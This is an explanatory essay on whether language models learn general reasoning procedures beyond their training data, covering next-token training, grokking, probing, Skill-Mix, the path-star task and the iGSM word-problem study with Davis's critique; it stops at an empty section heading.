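# Do language models learn general reasoning skills beyond their training data, and what would that mean for the "general" in AGI?

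## What does it mean for a language model to learn a reasoning skill?

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. People use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, to solve mathematics problems, write software and answer questions that take several steps of inference. Researchers disagree about whether a model that does these tasks correctly has learned procedures that also work on problems unlike any in its training text, or patterns that work only on problems similar to those in that text.

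The disagreement bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a small model had learned a useful skill its training did not require, and suggested that this might be an early sign of where "the G in AGI" comes from. Within days, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024) that most of the claimed results were untrue or misleading. The wider argument has continued over far larger models. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) discussed both their gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a critique from Apple researchers, who had found that accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions.

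### From the next word to written reasoning

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to each next token, given all the text before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the subject with the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. If it draws "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77.

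A neural network, made of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, computes the probabilities. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used to study how predictable English is. The player guesses what comes next, hears the right answer and continues. When a model is trained, each correction adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely next time. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the sentence above continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the penalty is about 2.53. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole training text.

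Pretraining is next-token prediction on a large body of text, and it produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows. The two main kinds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), are further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so an account of what models learn must cover post-training as well as pretraining.

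Much of that extra computation goes into written reasoning (also called a chain of thought or a trace), the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that sits up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer line by line. A model with it goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so later steps can use earlier results.

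### A memorised answer, a template and a procedure

Suppose a network has to add two numbers from 0 to 22 modulo 23, which means adding them and subtracting 23 if the result is 23 or more. For example, 17 + 13 is 30, which becomes 7. The network could follow this rule, or it could store the answers for all 23 × 23 = 529 ordered pairs in a table. If every pair appeared in training, both methods would score 100%.

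Stephen Wolfram illustrates the same distinction with cannonballs in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023). Someone who wants to know how long a ball takes to fall from each floor of the Tower of Pisa can time a drop from every floor and list the results, or can find a formula that also works for floors nobody has tested.

A template falls between a memorised answer and a general procedure, and the difference between the three shows in longer sums. For example, 17 + 13 + 5 is 12 modulo 23. A memorised answer covers only that sum. A template is a memorised solution form with slots for new names and numbers, such as "add the numbers in the first two slots, then add the number in the third". This template handles all 12,167 sums of three numbers modulo 23, but not sums of four. A procedure is a sequence of operations that gives right answers across a whole class of inputs, including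 inputs that were not in the training data. Here, it would add each number to a running total until none were left.

A procedure can rely on memorised facts. Children use memorised times tables to do long multiplication, and we still say they can multiply. This matters for the 2024 dispute because Ye and colleagues used word problems with arithmetic modulo 23. Davis observed that the training set must have contained each of the 529 possible additions many times, so correct sums are not evidence that a model learned a rule for addition. Any reasoning skill in such problems must lie in choosing which quantities to combine, and in what order.

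Experimenters test whether a network has memorized a lookup table or learned a rule by holding some pairs out of training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses addition modulo 97, which has 9,409 pairs. The network trains on 1,882 of them and is tested on the other 7,527. A network that had only memorized a table would have no entry for a held-out pair and would guess right about once in 97 tries, whereas one that had learned the rule would get every pair right. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced this kind of test for small networks in *Grokking* (2022) and likened it to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

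Networks have reached perfect training scores without learning the rule. Power and colleagues found that on a more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks memorised the training pairs but did not learn to fill in the rest of the table within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of it.

An experimenter needs to choose the held-back pairs with some care, because addition gives the same result in either order and a network can easily learn to ignore order without learning to add. If the experimenter holds back a random fifth of the 529 pairs, roughly three-quarters of those will still have their mirror image in the training set (13 + 17 for 17 + 13). A lookup table that ignores order would get all of those right. Holding back both orders together prevents this.

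A low average penalty in training is not evidence that a language model has learned a rule. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) points out that a model able to represent any function would reach the lowest possible average penalty by reproducing how often each token follows each string in the training text. Such a model would amount to a very large table of those frequencies.

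For ordinary language, though, nobody could fill in such a table. Wolfram counts about 40,000 common English words, which make 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion triples, while a crawl of the web contains perhaps a few hundred billion words. A model therefore has to estimate probabilities for word sequences that never occurred in its training text. Every working language model goes beyond its training data in this weak sense, but researchers disagree about how far beyond it models go.

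### How new is a new problem?

Test problems are in distribution if they come from the same source as the training problems, and out of distribution if they differ from them in some stated way. The held-out pairs above are in distribution because they are new but of exactly the same kind as the training pairs. Tests can differ from training in several ways, and a model that handles one kind of difference may fail on another.

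- **New numbers:** training included 17 + 13 and the test asks for 17 + 14.
- **Longer problems:** training stopped at sums of three numbers and the test has thirty.
- **New combinations of known steps:** training had sums and products separately and the test asks for (4 + 9) × 6.
- **A new notation:** the test writes the same sum as XVII + XIII.
- **A new subject:** after training on sums, the model has to work out which of four suspects could have been in the library at noon.

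Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of generalisation tests, notes that this ability has a clear mathematical definition but is hard to pin down empirically.

Davis disagrees with Ye and colleagues about how much credit each kind of novelty deserves. Ye and colleagues treat success on problems longer than any in training as a sign of real skill. Davis calls this sense of "out of distribution" entirely unimportant. He compares it to an image classifier that learns to tell cats from toasters and then also manages dogs and blenders, which is technically a new test but not a very impressive result.

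The comparison probably understates the value of testing on longer problems. A template for three numbers fails on four, so a model that solves the longer problem isn't just applying that template. But this kind of test doesn't measure whether the model could handle another notation or subject, which is closer to what most people mean by a general skill.

We can't apply any of these labels to a test without knowing what the training text contained, and for a model trained on the web, usually nobody outside the developer knows. Ye and colleagues say this is why they trained a model from scratch on problems they had generated themselves. They argue that even if a published test question never leaked into the training text, the model may have seen almost the same question with different numbers, and could then answer it using a template.

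### Two readings of "beyond the training data"

Learning a reasoning skill can mean solving examples the model never saw, or it can mean acquiring skills its training never rewarded. The clock arithmetic shows that a model can do either without the other. A network that fills in the held-out sums has gone beyond its training examples, but it has learned only addition, which its training rewarded. Suppose the network also records which of the two numbers is larger. The sum modulo 23 does not depend on that, so the network would have learned something its training did not reward. A network that had only memorised its table might contain the same record and still fail on every held-out pair.

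The two claims also require different evidence. Researchers need only held-out problems to test whether a model solves unseen examples. To show that it learned an unrewarded skill, they have to establish what the training rewarded and then find the skill, often by looking inside the model. Researchers can disagree about what the training rewarded. Ye and colleagues count a skill as extra if every training problem can be solved without it. Davis replies that the model was learning to predict the next token, not to solve problems, and that the supposedly extra skill probably helped with prediction.

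Arguments about reasoning often shift between these two readings. Ye and colleagues claim in one paper both that a model solves longer problems than any it trained on and that it learns a skill it did not need. Davis rejects both claims, saying that the longer problems are only trivially new and that the model did need the skill. Either objection could be right without refuting the other claim.

### What a probe can and cannot show

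When a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. These change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test whether some fact can be read from them. For the clock arithmetic, a researcher would run many pairs of numbers through the trained network, record the activations at some layer, label each record by which number is larger, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on new pairs, the activations contain that information in some form.

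Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the ways probing can mislead. The probe may learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network. One check is a control task, in which researchers replace the true labels with random ones that a probe can fit only by memorising. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its accuracy is little evidence about the network. The check suits facts about single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend it to facts about whole sentences, which is a drawback for studying reasoning. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because most probes are linear, meaning they can only take weighted sums of the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information a linear probe misses may still be present in a nonlinear form.

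The main weakness of probing is that it may find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, so its success shows only a correlation. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this in small networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read from the activations how deeply nested a position was, how far apart two positions were in the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. Deleting the information about depth or distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers cut the network's access to the bracket due to close next.

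The information that probes can read from part of a model doesn't always match what affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but replacing the activations there with those from another image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count.

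Researchers usually address this problem with interventions of this sort. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common version, in which researchers use a probe to find a feature in the activations, remove that feature and measure how much worse the model performs.

The remedy is harder to apply to skills that training never rewarded. If the task doesn't need the skill, removing it may leave performance on that task unchanged, which is also what would happen if the model never used the information. A researcher would need another task on which the skill ought to help. A successful probe alone is weak evidence, because networks readily pick up useless information. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which models were trained on data where a given property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could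 still learn to predict the property from those models.

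## Why might predicting the next word produce reasoning procedures, and why might it not?

Next-token training scores a model only on the probability it gives to each next token, not on its reasoning. It might still produce reasoning because some tokens seem very hard to predict without it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known example in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. He described a detective novel in which the detective announces the culprit's name on the last page, and argued that a model able to predict that name must have understood the plot and the clues.

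The example assumes that only reasoning would reveal the name. But a model may have trained on reviews that reveal the ending, or it may do fairly well by guessing the least suspicious guest. The example also assumes that training will find the reasoning if it helps. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that guesses evenly among the suspects has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, at the name, while one that solves the crime has almost none. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is 0.000023 per token. Learning grammar and spelling reduces the loss far more. It is not obvious that training would find the reasoning for so small an improvement, unless the same skills also helped in many other places.

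### From single skills to combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, built a mathematical theory on that last possibility. They divide the penalty into a part no model can avoid, because writers can choose different words, and an excess that comes from the model's mistakes. Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any reader can tell who feared violence, so if a model gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, its whole penalty of ln 2 (about 0.69) is excess.

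The theory takes as given a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier experiments:

average penalty = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The unavoidable part of the penalty is 1.61. For a model with a billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives an average penalty of about 2.50. Making both ten times larger lowers the penalty only to 2.05, but it halves the excess over 1.61, from 0.89 to 0.44. Arora and Goyal argue that this is why a small change in the average penalty can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

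They then assume that understanding any short text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?" can test that understanding. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that need it. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and that this is low enough to guarantee competence in most single skills. A model ten times larger makes mistakes on about 5%. If the texts are joined in twos, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake, and each draws on random pairs of skills as the original texts drew on random single skills. The same calculation therefore gives the larger model the guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four.

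Arora and Goyal illustrate this with an example of 10,000 skills. If a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such groups, so most of them cannot have appeared in its training data.

Much of this conclusion is built into the assumption that texts combine skills at random. If they do, almost every new text needs a new combination, and a model that keeps improving on new texts must be coping with new combinations. But real texts don't combine skills at random. Legal reasoning often appears with knowledge of contracts and seldom with knowledge of knitting. The guarantee also covers only texts from the same source as the training data, as Arora and Goyal acknowledge, and it is about how many answers are correct, not how a model reached them.

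### Counting combinations with Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on chatbots in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, including metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring B from "if A then B" and A), and 100 fairly uncommon topics. For each test they picked k skills and one topic at random, and the chatbot had to use every skill in at most k − 1 sentences on that topic. One sample answer about sewing began "If needles were the keys to crafting melodies" and earned points for metaphor and red herring but not for modus ponens.

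GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, earned full marks on 94% of two-skill tests, 36% of five-skill tests and 29% of six-skill tests, counting the best of three attempts. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat did so on 28% of two-skill tests and 2% of three-skill tests. GPT-4 also graded the answers. The researchers checked samples by hand, and in a small trial, human graders' marks differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's.

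One hundred skills taken five at a time give about 75 million combinations, and 100 topics raise that to about 7.5 billion. That looks like too many for any model to have seen them all. The raw count does not settle the matter, though, because Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a large public training set, has up to 50 billion sentences. What matters is how rarely the skills and topics occur together. Once the researchers had removed the commonest skills, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44% and that of a topic at no more than 0.22%. If skills occur independently, the expected number of passages containing a given five skills and topic is at most

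0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations would appear in the training text, and about 0.1% of the six-skill ones. On this harder version of the test, GPT-4 earned full marks 12% of the time with five skills and 8% with six. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, at least two-fifths of its five-skill successes would have been on new combinations.

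The five-skill result has little margin for error. Yu and colleagues tested the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and they used RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's unpublished training data. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) estimated that a training set of 2 trillion tokens would contain 11% of five-skill combinations, and noted that GPT-4's may have been larger. The six-skill result is much stronger because GPT-4's score was about 80 times the estimated share of six-skill combinations in the training data.

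Zhao and colleagues also tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills from examples. They trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4, some showing one skill and others combining two or three. The combined skills were all literary or rhetorical. Skills from other categories, such as logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs, appeared only one at a time. After training, the rate of full marks for combining three of these other skills rose from 4% to 37% for LLaMA and from 8% to 49% for Mistral. Mistral also improved from 1% to 13% with five skills, although no training text had combined more than three. Training on single-skill texts alone produced three-skill scores of only 5% and 20%, so most of the gain came from seeing skills combined. Zhao and colleagues call this ability to combine skills a "meta-skill", but add that the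 skills were still closely related.

More recently, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) tested a model with three billion weights that was poor at modus ponens and at statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is usually true of a group to one member). The experimenters taught it each skill separately by training new tokens to stand for that skill. When they used the tokens together, the model produced texts showing both skills with high accuracy, though the tokens had not been trained together.

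These all test composition in short pieces of writing. A sentence that contains a valid inference and a metaphor shows that a model can combine the two, but it doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps.

### The order in which skills appear

If models build complex skills out of simpler ones, the simpler ones should appear first during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using copies saved at intervals over up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

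The models learned copying first, then simple operations on strings of letters, and multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar even in models trained on different data. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, models reached the accuracy threshold on a composite task no earlier than on its parts. In 19 cases they reached it on the composite task before one of the parts, and in 3 cases before both.

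This fits the idea of composition but is only modest evidence for it. A model can go wrong at either step of a two-step task, so it will tend to pass a fixed accuracy threshold later even if it learned the task as a separate pattern. Agreement between models also dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

### When the training text shows its working

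*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, October 2026) gives a more specific condition under which next-token training should produce a procedure. The paper deals with text in which the next token depends only on the last c tokens. One can draw such text as a de Bruijn graph, with one node for every possible run of c tokens and an arrow for every token that can follow it. A piece of written reasoning is then a path through the graph.

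The map has far fewer arrows than routes. With ten possible tokens and c = 3, the full map has 1,000 nodes and 10,000 arrows, while the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. A model that has learned every arrow can follow routes it has never seen, much as a driver who knows every junction can make a new journey. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needed to cover nearly all routes grows at most in proportion to the number of arrows. They also prove that, in the maps they construct, routes of at most 2c + 1 steps cover every arrow, so training on short examples can be enough to solve long problems. In experiments on artificial data, networks trained on as few as one in 100 billion routes could reproduce more than 95% of all routes.

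A step in ordinary written reasoning often depends on something many lines back. A writer can avoid this by restating the current state of the problem, so that the next step depends only on the latest few words. Nadgir and colleagues tested the effect of restating by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some training solutions gave only the operations, such as "subtract 10" and "divide by −4". Others also wrote out the new equation after each operation.

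| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Operations, with the new equation after each one | 97.3% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Answer only | 56.4% |

Written steps without the intermediate equations were hardly better than no steps. Even when that model got the right answer, its steps were wrong 16.6% of the time, which suggests it was largely guessing the answer from how the whole problem looked. This is what the researchers mean by pattern recognition, which they inferred from the model's behaviour, not its activations.

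A second experiment rules out solution length alone as the explanation. The model answered questions about where people in a story believed an object was. It scored 86.6% when trained to record the state of people and objects after each event, and 43.8% when trained to write narration of roughly similar length that described only the changes.

Step-by-step reasoning made the model more vulnerable to errors in its working. The researchers inserted random operations into the equation solver's working, with a 30% chance at each step. The model that wrote out every equation then solved 190 problems, while the model that wrote none solved 428. The first model depended on its working, so errors there carried through to the answer. Its accuracy also fell significantly on problems longer than the 12 operations it had trained on, so the procedure was less general than the theory might suggest.

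Some evidence suggests that larger models also reason locally. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B to the question and its most recent tokens. On school mathematics problems whose correct solutions ran to more than 992 tokens, the model kept 75% of its usual accuracy with a window of 70 tokens. When the 70 tokens were instead picked at random from its earlier working, it got nothing right. However, Qwen3 had also been through post-training, so we can infer little from this result about how the model learned to work this way.

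### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages describe, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot work out a useful reply because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

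Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend by them, which usually concerns something outside language. Their conclusion may be true of meaning in this sense even if a model can learn reasoning procedures from text. The rule for adding modulo 23 is a relation among symbols, and the octopus could learn it from enough sums without ever counting objects. Power and colleagues' small networks did something similar, filling in missing sums even though each number was only an arbitrary symbol in their input. The bear is also a harder test for the octopus than for a chatbot, because the chatbot's training text includes plenty about bears and sticks.

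Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mainly about the costs and harms of large models. They describe a language model as stitching together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning, which readers then supply.

Later writers often treat the "stochastic parrot" claim as a claim about copying. Arora and Goyal summarise it as the view that every learned behaviour was already in the training text, and Yu and colleagues say a model has gone beyond a parrot if it uses combinations of skills it never saw in training. But stitching pieces together can also produce new combinations. The Skill-Mix results are good evidence against the copying version of the claim, but they provide little evidence about the original version, which was about meaning.

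### A task that defeats next-token training

Another objection is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 87%. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reply that this is a problem with carrying out a plan, and that checking and backtracking might fix it. They are more concerned that training might fail to teach the plan at all, and they designed the path-star task to demonstrate this failure.

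A path-star graph has a start node with D arms leading away from it. The model receives all the connections in shuffled order, the start node, and a target node at the end of one arm. It has to write out that arm from start to target. The following example shows four of the arms from a graph in Frydenlund (2025), *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, where the start is 29 and the target is 2.

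- 29 → 12 → 6 → 59 → 2
- 29 → 25 → 26 → 47 → 9
- 29 → 46 → 55 → 23 → 52
- 29 → 17 → 38 → 58 → 34

A person can solve this by starting at 2 and working backwards to 12. The only real decision is where to go from 29. But ordinary next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each node given all the correct earlier nodes.

| Correct nodes in view | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
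|---|---|---|
| 29 | 12 | Tracing back from 2 through 59 and 6 |
| 29, 12 | 6 | Finding the connection that starts at 12 |
| 29, 12, 6 | 59 | Finding the connection that starts at 6 |
| 29, 12, 6, 59 | 2 | Finding the connection that starts at 59 |

The model quickly learns the lookup in the last three rows, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. After that, the model learns nothing more from those rows. Only the first row still requires tracing backwards, and a partly correct method gets no credit there. If each of three backward steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 1,000 sequences to search, and a sequence with two correct steps would do no better than one with none. Training can also favor computing something early because later predictions reuse it (pre-caching), but here the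 later lookups don't need the backward trace.

The model therefore picks one of the D arms at random and follows it perfectly, reaching the right end once in D tries on average. With four arms, its penalty is ln 4 at the first choice and almost zero at the other three nodes. The average is about 0.35, which looks good even though the model fails three times out of four.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in another type called Mamba. They trained models on up to 200,000 graphs, until the models fitted the training data perfectly, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Accuracy stayed at about 1/D. When given a random first node, most of the models followed its arm almost without error, as expected if they had learned the cheat.

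### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to have the model write the path backwards from the target. It can then find each node with a single lookup from the one before, and even models trained from scratch solved the task this way. This agrees with the equation experiment, where next-token training also worked well once the text included the intermediate results.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct earlier nodes with uninformative tokens, which made the cheat impossible. On some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples, and they learned the nodes nearest the target first. In most cases, though, the models could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise concluded that this method did not work consistently.

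Frydenlund disputes how much the failure reveals about next-token prediction. He confirmed that small transformers failed the standard task even on graphs with nine nodes, but they learned it when he hid or replaced only some of the earlier nodes during training. The models then sometimes had to cross two or three connections at once, which gave them practice at parts of the full search. Frydenlund concludes that the task is hard because it is too minimal to contain easier subtasks to learn from, and he calls the original claim unfounded or at least extremely limited. This seems a fair objection to generalising from path-star graphs to ordinary text, which contains problems of many sizes. But his masking method also struggled as the graphs grew, so it did not give the models a search procedure that worked on graphs of every size.

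Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict several future tokens at once. These models consistently beat next-token models at finding paths, at logic problems and at a number puzzle called Countdown. The paper also proves that this training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to look at the end node first and trace the path backwards. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. These models solved close to 100% of path-star problems in every layout tested. Reinforcement learning is another possible alternative, since it can reward a whole answer instead of each token.

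## What did the experiment behind the "G in AGI" claim find?

Ordinary next-token training usually fails to teach a model to plan on path-star graphs, but Ye and colleagues reported that it seems to succeed on arithmetic word problems. They released their paper in July 2024 and published a shorter version in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They trained small models only on these problems, then asked whether the models had learned to solve them in general and whether they had learned anything more.

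### Why the researchers made their own problems

GSM8K, the standard collection of school word problems, has about 8,500 problems. In one, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she still needs $5.

GSM8K was unsuitable because a model might already have seen its questions, and because its training set of 7,500 problems is too small to train a language model from scratch. Other researchers had used GPT-4 to write more problems, but Ye and colleagues expected those to repeat the solution forms of the originals, of which there are at most about 8,000.

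They therefore wrote a program, iGSM, that can generate an unlimited number of word problems. The main challenge in these problems is working out which quantities depend on which. They require no common sense, such as knowing that a burning candle gets shorter. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so even a small model can memorise the tables, and failures are unlikely to come from multiplication errors. The researchers say their conclusions would be the same with 2003 in place of 23.

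### How iGSM builds a problem

Each problem starts from one of four hierarchies of things that contain other things, with about 100 items at each level. One hierarchy runs from schools to classrooms to backpacks to stationery, and another from ecosystems to creatures to organs to cells. The program picks two to four neighbouring levels, takes a few items from each, and decides which items can contain which. The result is the structure graph, and every link in it becomes a quantity in the problem, such as the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio.

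Other quantities follow from the hierarchy but are never stated in the problem. The total number of backpacks in a film studio is the sum of the different kinds. For the total in a school, the solver has to multiply the number of classrooms of each type by the backpacks in each, then add the results. No problem mentions that a messenger backpack is a kind of backpack, so a model can learn this only by seeing many problems.

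Next, the program makes a dependency graph, which records what each quantity is calculated from. It first builds the part needed for the answer, which ends at the quantity in the question and has an exact number of operations. Then it adds quantities that the answer does not need. Finally, it writes one sentence for each stated quantity and shuffles the sentences, so a solver can't just calculate the quantities in the order they appear.

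The sentences are stilted. One reads "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17." In more natural English, the easy example that Ye and colleagues give is as follows:

- Riverview High's film studios number 5 times the sum of the backpacks in each film studio and the school daypacks in each dance studio.
- Each film studio has 12 more school daypacks than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios.
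- Central High has as many film studios as there are school daypacks in each dance studio and messenger backpacks in each film studio together.
- Riverview High's dance studios equal the sum of four numbers: the backpacks, messenger backpacks and school daypacks in each film studio, and the backpacks at Central High.
- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.

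One question in the training text is "How many backpacks does Central High have?" A written solution follows, which gives each quantity a random letter and calculates it in one sentence.

| Letter | Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | School daypacks in each dance studio | Given | 17 |
| W | Messenger backpacks in each film studio | Given | 13 |
| B | Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
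| g | School daypacks in each film studio | 12 + (13 + 7) = 32 | 9 |
| w | Backpacks in each film studio | 9 + 13 = 22 | 22 |
| c | Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

The answer is 16. The problem doesn't state either of the last two quantities, so the solver has to work them out from the hierarchy. Central High has no dance studios, because anything the problem leaves out counts as zero. The solution takes seven operations, with two additions for g and one operation for each of the other rows.

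The solution leaves out both Riverview High quantities because the answer doesn't depend on them. The number of dance studios there is a sum of four numbers, one of which is the answer, so it can't be worked out until the answer is known. Every solution in the training data likewise contains only necessary quantities, each placed after the ones it depends on.

### Training and test problems

The main model has 12 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It uses the design of the smallest GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with a newer way of encoding the positions of words. The researchers trained separate models on two sets of problems. Problems in the medium set, iGSM-med, have up to 20 stated quantities and 15 operations, and those in the hard set, iGSM-hard, have up to 28 and 21. The researchers also made versions with the question before the problem instead of after it.

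The program generated new problems throughout training. A medium model trained for 100,000 steps, with 512 passages of 768 tokens per step, or about 39 billion tokens in total. Most of the problems were easy because the program drew two random numbers between 1 and 15 and used the smaller as the number of operations. More than a third of the problems needed three operations or fewer, and only about one in 225 needed all 15. The researchers found that including more easy problems helped the model learn. This may also help explain why the training worked here and not on path-star graphs, since iGSM has plenty of the easier subtasks that Frydenlund found missing there.

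To keep training and test problems apart, the researchers reduced each solution to a template. They replaced every number with zero, renamed the letters in order of appearance, and replaced each quantity's name with its type, either "stated" or "implied". They used about three-quarters of the templates for training and the rest for testing, so no test solution was a training solution with different names and numbers.

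Ye and colleagues estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates for medium problems with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for hard problems with 21. They made these estimates by generating random problems and checking for repeated templates. If 100,000 random problems all have different templates, for example, the total number of templates is probably about 100,000², or 10 billion. A model with 100 million weights could not store all the templates.

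### Accuracy on longer problems

The test program checked every step of each solution, so a model got no credit for reaching the right answer through a wrong calculation. Each result below comes from 4,096 problems that end with the question.

| Operations in test (medium model) | Accuracy | Operations in test (hard model) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15, as in training | 99.9% | Up to 21, as in training | 100% |
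| 15 | 99.1% | 21 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 28 | 94.4% |
| 21 | 87.9% | 29 | 92.0% |
| 22 | 84.0% | 30 | 90.6% |
| 23 | 76.8% | 31 | 86.8% |
| | | 32 | 82.8% |

The longer test problems needed more operations than any in training but were about the same length in tokens, so the model was handling longer reasoning rather than longer text. Ye and colleagues conclude that it had learned some real reasoning skill instead of memorising templates.

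Like success on longer sums, these results rule out the possibility that the model relied on templates for whole solutions. But accuracy falls much faster than it would if the model applied one procedure equally well at every length. If the risk of an error at each operation had stayed the same as in the 15-operation problems, the medium model would have solved about 98.6% of the 23-operation problems. It solved 76.8%, so whatever it learned became less reliable as problems grew longer.

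The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) followed the same recipe and got 39.7% at 23 operations when they also required every step to be valid.

The researchers also tested the models on re-asked problems, which keep the original text but ask about a different quantity. In the school example, they might ask how many school daypacks each film studio has. The answer is 9, and finding it requires only the first four rows of the table. The medium model solved 91.6% of re-asked 20-operation problems, and the hard model solved 91.3% of re-asked 28-operation problems. These are good scores for questions in positions that never occurred in training, but they are lower than the models' scores on ordinary training problems, even though a re-asked question can need fewer operations than the original.

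### Three levels of skill

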